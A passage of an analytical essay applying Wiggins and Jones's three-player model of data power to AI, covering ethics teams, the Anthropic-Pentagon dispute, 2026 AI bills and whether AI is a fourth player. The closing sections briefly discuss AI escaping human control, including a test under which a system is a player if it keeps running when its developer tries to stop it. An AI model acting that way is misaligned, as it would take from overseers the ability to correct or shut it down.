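Companies have also hired people to criticise their work. Timnit Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team and in 2020 co-wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, the technology behind chatbots, including their energy use and the biases in text that companies had collected in quantities too large to examine. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She set conditions for agreeing and said that if Google didn't meet them, she would discuss a date for leaving. Google announced that it had accepted her resignation, but Gebru says it fired her.

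Nearly 2,700 Google employees signed a letter of protest. The company's chief executive apologised for how the episode had made people doubt their place at Google, and the company changed some of its procedures for reviewing research and handling departures. Two months later it fired the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, saying she had broken its rules on confidential files. The paper came out anyway and became one of the best-known critiques of language models. Gebru founded an independent research institute, where Google has no say over what she publishes.

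Wiggins and Jones conclude that an ethics team can become a "fig leaf" when its advice conflicts with profit and the team has no authority to enforce it. Wiggins told Future Hindsight in 2023 that technology companies were giving up on such teams. Twitter had cut most of its machine-learning ethics team in November 2022, and Microsoft had recently laid off one of its ethics teams.

Wiggins and Jones contrast this with medicine. For forty years the US government ran a study in Tuskegee, Alabama, that left Black men with syphilis untreated. After newspapers exposed it in 1972, Congress set up a commission to define ethical research. Its Belmont Report of 1978 set out principles of respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Jones told Hendrix that the review process, which many scientists find arduous and annoying, gives the principles force. A federally funded researcher who wants to experiment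 on people needs a review board's approval. That arrangement has lasted almost half a century. Facebook created a similar process for itself after a public outcry in 2014 over an experiment on its users' emotions, but a company can abolish a board it set up voluntarily.

### Users, voters, the press and cities

People outside a company can withhold their data or money, but doing so for long is hard. In January 2021 WhatsApp told users to accept new terms on sharing data with Facebook, and millions downloaded rival apps such as Signal. WhatsApp postponed the deadline by three months and then introduced the terms, though it dropped its threat to limit the accounts of people who refused. Most users stayed because a messaging app is useful only if their friends use it too.

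Users can check companies more effectively when they have legal rights to use. Turki (2026), in *Digitaler Omnibus*, reports that Uber drivers have used GDPR's right of access to find out how the company's software managed them. She also describes a European Trade Union Institute study that found the Commission's proposed Omnibus would weaken workers' data rights. The proposal would let companies refuse some requests made for purposes other than data protection, which might include pursuing a dispute over pay or dismissal.

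Voters helped produce California's privacy law. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, collected more than 600,000 signatures for a ballot measure in 2018, and the legislature hurriedly passed its own law so that he would withdraw the measure. Two years later voters approved a stronger version, which legislators may amend only in ways that further its purpose. The law is therefore harder to weaken than an ordinary statute, and much harder to weaken than a company's promise.

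Wiggins told Future Hindsight that companies respond to prominent criticism in the press partly because it pressures the officials who regulate them. After newspapers reported in 2018 that Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users, the FTC investigated Facebook and fined it $5 billion. If no agency is willing to follow up, a company may only need to wait until the press coverage ends.

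Jones said on the same podcast that much of the most important advocacy was happening in cities and states, and he encouraged parents to question the software their children's schools adopt. San Francisco barred its police and other departments from using facial recognition in 2019, and several cities followed. In 2020 Amazon suspended police use of its facial recognition system. New Orleans adopted a ban the same year but loosened it less than two years later amid concern about crime. Jones thinks local campaigns matter because surveillance technology quickly comes to seem normal once a city has it, which makes it harder to remove than to keep out.

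### Coalitions

Wiggins and Jones's book calls for "concentrated political action" (quoted in The Nation, 2023). They don't expect participants to agree on much else, and Jones told Future Hindsight that insisting on shared values would make political action impossible. The House bill on buying data, for instance, drew support from progressive Democrats and from conservative Republicans who distrust federal agencies.

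In 2016 the FBI asked a court to make Apple write software to unlock the iPhone of one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. The American Civil Liberties Union supported Apple, as did Google and Facebook, whose data collection the ACLU had often criticised. The FBI found another way into the phone and dropped its request, so the courts never settled whether the government could compel a company to do this. Five years later Apple introduced its tracking prompt, and Facebook bought full-page newspaper advertisements to oppose it.

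## The framework applied to AI

ChatGPT came out less than four months before *How Data Happened*, so interviewers in 2023 also asked Wiggins and Jones about AI. That May, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI, left Google to speak freely about the danger of AI gaining power over humans.

### Wiggins on AI domination

Wiggins told Future Hindsight that AI was unlikely to dominate humans in our lifetime. AI is "created by, deployed by, maintained by humans", he said, and he doubted that it could become autonomous enough to escape them. He was more concerned that algorithms were already widening inequalities and that governments were using systems whose decisions people could neither understand nor easily challenge. He added that such problems rarely trouble chief executives or celebrated scientists like Hinton. Jones also worried that talk of human extinction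 would crowd out discussion of these harms, though he thought public debate would be richer with both kinds of criticism.

The reason Wiggins gave is less convincing now that AI writes most of the code at the leading labs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, without human help, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, which is a kind of maintenance, but only 25 percent at writing the code that serves models to users.

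That doesn't refute his conclusion. People still decide which models to train, pay for the computing and choose when to release the result, just as an owner who automates a factory still owns it. But people who do the work themselves see most of what happens. When AI agents do it, people keep the authority, but their control depends on how well they can check the agents' work.

Automation also changes the three-player game even if no AI becomes autonomous. Employees have power over a company because it needs their talent. A lab that needs fewer engineers loses less when some of them refuse to build something, so people power could shrink even if Wiggins is right about domination.

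In brief later remarks on a podcast for the data company Alation, recorded in October 2024, he said he was "not bullish" on the singularity, the supposed point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and control, "arriving anytime soon". He called AI's abilities jagged, meaning that computers do some things much better than people expect and others much worse, and said this had been true for decades. OpenAI's figures fit that description, but they also show the agents' overall success rate doubling in seven months, so the tasks AI fails at today are a poor guide to what it will fail at over a lifetime.

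In February 2026 Wiggins spoke at Columbia on AI hype. The event listing, the Center for Science and Society's *Mapping AI* (2026), included the question of whether AI is sentient. In a Columbia College interview that June, he discussed attention and education. He said that a very well-funded economy has profited from interrupting people for some twenty years, and that AI makes this problem worse. He does not appear to have publicly revisited his 2023 judgement about domination.

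### From instability to hope

Wiggins's optimism doesn't depend on that judgement, because it starts from the premise that no player can act alone. Companies need governments to create markets and people to supply data, money and labour. Jones adds that past settlements were choices, such as Congress's decision to leave companies out of the Privacy Act in 1974. He accepts the common complaint that technology moves faster than law but rejects the idea that technology determines what the law must become. He told Future Hindsight that a society can adopt the car without cutting a highway through the Bronx and destroying the communities there.

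The remaining premise is that norms, unlike laws, can change fast, and Wiggins's example was his own profession. When ChatGPT appeared, some educators wanted to ban it at once. Within months, others were asking whether part of their job was to teach students to use it wisely. A settled norm is taking much longer, and three years later Wiggins was still working on the question as an adviser to Columbia College on AI. He said that learning requires struggling with ideas, which these tools are supposed to make unnecessary, and that instructors need assignments that don't reward students for skipping that work.

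Wiggins concludes from these premises that people can still affect the outcome. He also argues that people who think nothing can be done consent, and that their consent helps the companies they have given up resisting.

Expectations can also work against the public. Wiggins told Alation that companies may stop hiring software engineers because managers don't know what AI will soon do, even if it hasn't replaced any engineers yet. If investors and students then avoid the field, it shrinks mostly because people expected it to. Managers can act on a guess within one budget cycle, while legislators may need years to respond.

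The argument is a good reply to despair because it shows that the contest is open, but it gives no reason to expect that people will do well. Companies and governments can also gain power in an unstable game, and when technology changes faster than law, those who control the technology get to move first.

### Tarnoff's objection

Tarnoff thinks the book makes history look too easy to change. "Choices are always made within particular sets of constraints and incentives," he writes, and he asks how industrial capitalism, colonial rule and American military power set those constraints. Shifting some power among the three players may be enough if data does harm because technology is out of line with society's values. But if the harm comes from capitalism, imperialism and racism working together, he argues, people need a politics that changes the conditions under which anyone chooses.

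Jones had given a partial reply seven months before the review. He told Hendrix that the conditions behind ChatGPT, from lax privacy law to underpaid labour around the world, were not permanent. He said the corporate form in particular is a distinctive product of American law and development.

The authors do see structures, and they think people made them and could remake them. Tarnoff could answer that these structures also shape the legislatures that would have to remake them. Data labelers are the best evidence for his side. Time magazine reported in January 2023 that a contractor had paid people in Kenya less than $2 an hour to label violent and abusive text for OpenAI. These workers can't vote in American elections, OpenAI doesn't employ them directly, and they would lose their wages in a boycott. The forms of people power that Wiggins lists are mostly available to American citizens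 and to engineers with other job offers.

Tarnoff's examples of a different politics are truckers who smash their employers' monitoring devices with mallets, communities that run their own broadband networks, and gig workers who organise despite working through an app. Wiggins and Jones would count these as people power. They disagree with Tarnoff more about how much such action could achieve than about what to do next.

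### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute that began in early 2026 involved American military power, one of Tarnoff's structures. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems.

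Senator Ervin tried to use the state's power to restrain companies with his 1974 privacy bill. In the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, a company tried to restrain the state, and the state used its power as a customer to punish the company. The Pentagon's supporters can argue that an elected government should decide how the military uses a lawful product, and that no supplier should have a veto. Anthropic's supporters can reply that a seller may refuse a sale, and that existing law leaves gaps, such as the purchase of personal data from brokers. Both arguments have force because Congress hasn't settled the matter.

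In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and in mid-November the ruling still stood.

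Employees took part, but differently from 2018, when Google engineers fought their own managers over Project Maven. In 2026 hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting the limits set by Anthropic, a competitor, and more than thirty of them filed a court brief on its side. So many members of the public downloaded Claude that it reached the top of Apple's US app chart.

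OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. After users and staff criticized the agreement, OpenAI added clearer wording against domestic surveillance. They had used people power to win a concession from a company that wanted to keep them, but the Pentagon did not withdraw the designation.

The three powers explain much of this dispute, but only if none of them is treated as a single player. One court ruled against the government and another ruled for it, and a rival company took the work that Anthropic had lost. Jones said in 2023 that each of the three powers is divided within itself, which he presented as a source of hope. His description fits this case better than the image of a three-player game.

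### The midterms and the AI bills

In the November 2026 midterms, voters gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress by wide margins. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, electricity bills blamed on data centres and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026). Wiggins had wanted people to discuss present harms like these.

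It is harder to say how much AI mattered to the result. AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, according to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), in the AI policy publication Transformer. But the industry's campaign groups did poorly, and groups that favour stronger safety rules did well. Companies with different interests paid for campaigns on both sides, and Anthropic had given $20 million to one of the pro-safety groups, so the contest was not simply the public against companies. Voters chose between candidates whom those campaigns had helped or attacked.

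*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares the three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI that members of Congress had put forward by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

The proposals differ in how strictly they would regulate AI companies. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

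All three respond to fears closer to Hinton's than to the complaints about electricity bills and chatbots that candidates raised with voters. Jones's view that the two kinds of criticism can strengthen each other has held up better than Wiggins's wish to put one first. Anger about present harms helped make AI an election issue, which may help the newly elected Congress pass rules about future dangers.

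None of the three is law. Unless the present Congress acts before it ends in January 2027, members will have to reintroduce the proposals in the next one, and any of them would need President Trump's signature. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so a law written for today's models would first apply to very different ones. At the pace of 2026, the success rate of OpenAI's agents would double twice more in that time if it could exceed 100 percent.

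The Pentagon case suggests another difficulty, because the proposed regulator would belong to the same executive branch that penalised Anthropic after the company asked for limits on the government's use of Claude. A power to block dangerous models is a check on companies, but an administration could also use it, or threaten to, against a developer it disliked. Wiggins complained in 2023 that Americans have no checks on corporations like those they expect on government. If Congress creates some, the regulator will need checks of its own, such as published reasons for each decision and quick review by a court.

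### Whether AI is a fourth player

All these disputes are about who controls AI. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that some AI systems now hold power themselves. It adds AI as a fourth actor beside people, the state and enterprises, and one section is titled "A New Four Player Game". The text doesn't cite Wiggins or Jones. It credits the three-way balance to James Madison, Francis Fukuyama, and Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, so it reaches nearly the same three players through constitutional and political theory, while Wiggins reached them through Janeway's economics.

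Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues make a claim about function and leave aside whether AI is conscious or has a moral status. Lawyers began treating corporations as actors because other people already had to negotiate with them, regulate them and hold them to account, and nobody needed to believe that a corporation had a soul. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues propose a three-part test for a system: others must arrange their behaviour around its operations, treat its outputs as decisions that call for a response, and be unable to bypass or override it easily. One of their examples is a fraud detector that makes a bank freeze an account. Markets and cultures fail this test because they have no clear boundary and issue no identifiable decisions.

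The best reason to accept a fourth player is that a widely used system may have effects nobody intended. Suppose most large employers screen applicants with the same model, and it marks down people with gaps in their work history. An applicant with such a gap is then rejected by most of them, even though each employer only made a small purchase and the developer never decided to shut anyone out of the labour market. Looking only at the aims of companies and governments would miss this.

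But the test is too broad. A credit score from the 1970s would pass, since lenders acted on it and borrowers couldn't get around it. The authors' own cases also show people overriding the systems. In 2020 the British government used an algorithm to assign exam grades, and it marked down students from disadvantaged schools. After a public outcry, ministers abandoned it within days. The British welfare department's fraud detector supports the authors better. They report that it wrongly flagged about 200,000 legitimate claims, and that the department paused parts of it but kept the underlying logic, though that was still a choice officials made.

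The authors accept that AI's only authority comes from the institutions that rely on it. It can't apologise or promise to reform, so when it fails, somebody else has to repair the damage. They therefore propose duties of care for those who deploy AI, oversight bodies with subpoena power, local vetoes over its use and expiry dates on its authority to decide. Nearly all of these remedies bind a company or a public agency. Calling the system an actor could even help a company that wants to blame its software, and the authors say their scheme does not settle who is accountable for harm. The SAFE AI Act, by contrast, makes the developer answer for what the model does.

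Others see AI mainly as something people made from human material. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* describes language models as "remarkably good generative statistical models of human language" and argues that myths about superhuman machines obscure their real effects. Wiggins similarly told Alation that developers improve chatbots by paying people to compare answers according to a list of rules, so the product contains many human judgements, even when a company presents it as objective.

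*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) takes a position between the two. It describes AI agents as "autonomous delegates" that pursue goals somebody gives them and may compete directly with other people's agents. On this view there are still three players, but those with more or better agents can do far more than the rest. For example, a tenant with a basic assistant might have to negotiate against a landlord whose agents handle thousands of leases and learn from every one. Wiggins now co-leads an international project on foundation models and the "agentic economy", according to Columbia Engineering.

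A stricter test is based on what makes the other three players powerful. Each has aims that the others can't simply change, and each can withhold something the others need. An AI system would be a player if it pursued aims that no person or organisation had given it, controlled its own money or computing power, and could keep running when its developer tried to stop it. Being indispensable would not be enough, because the electricity grid is indispensable and isn't a player.

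Today's commercial models are instruments by that test, mostly of corporate power. The appeals court in the Anthropic case also assumed that Claude was an instrument when it accepted that the company's influence over Claude was a risk to the military. If Claude were a player, the Pentagon would have had to worry about Claude's own aims as well as about Anthropic. The assumption holds only while developers can understand, correct and shut down their models, and they are handing more of that work to the models.
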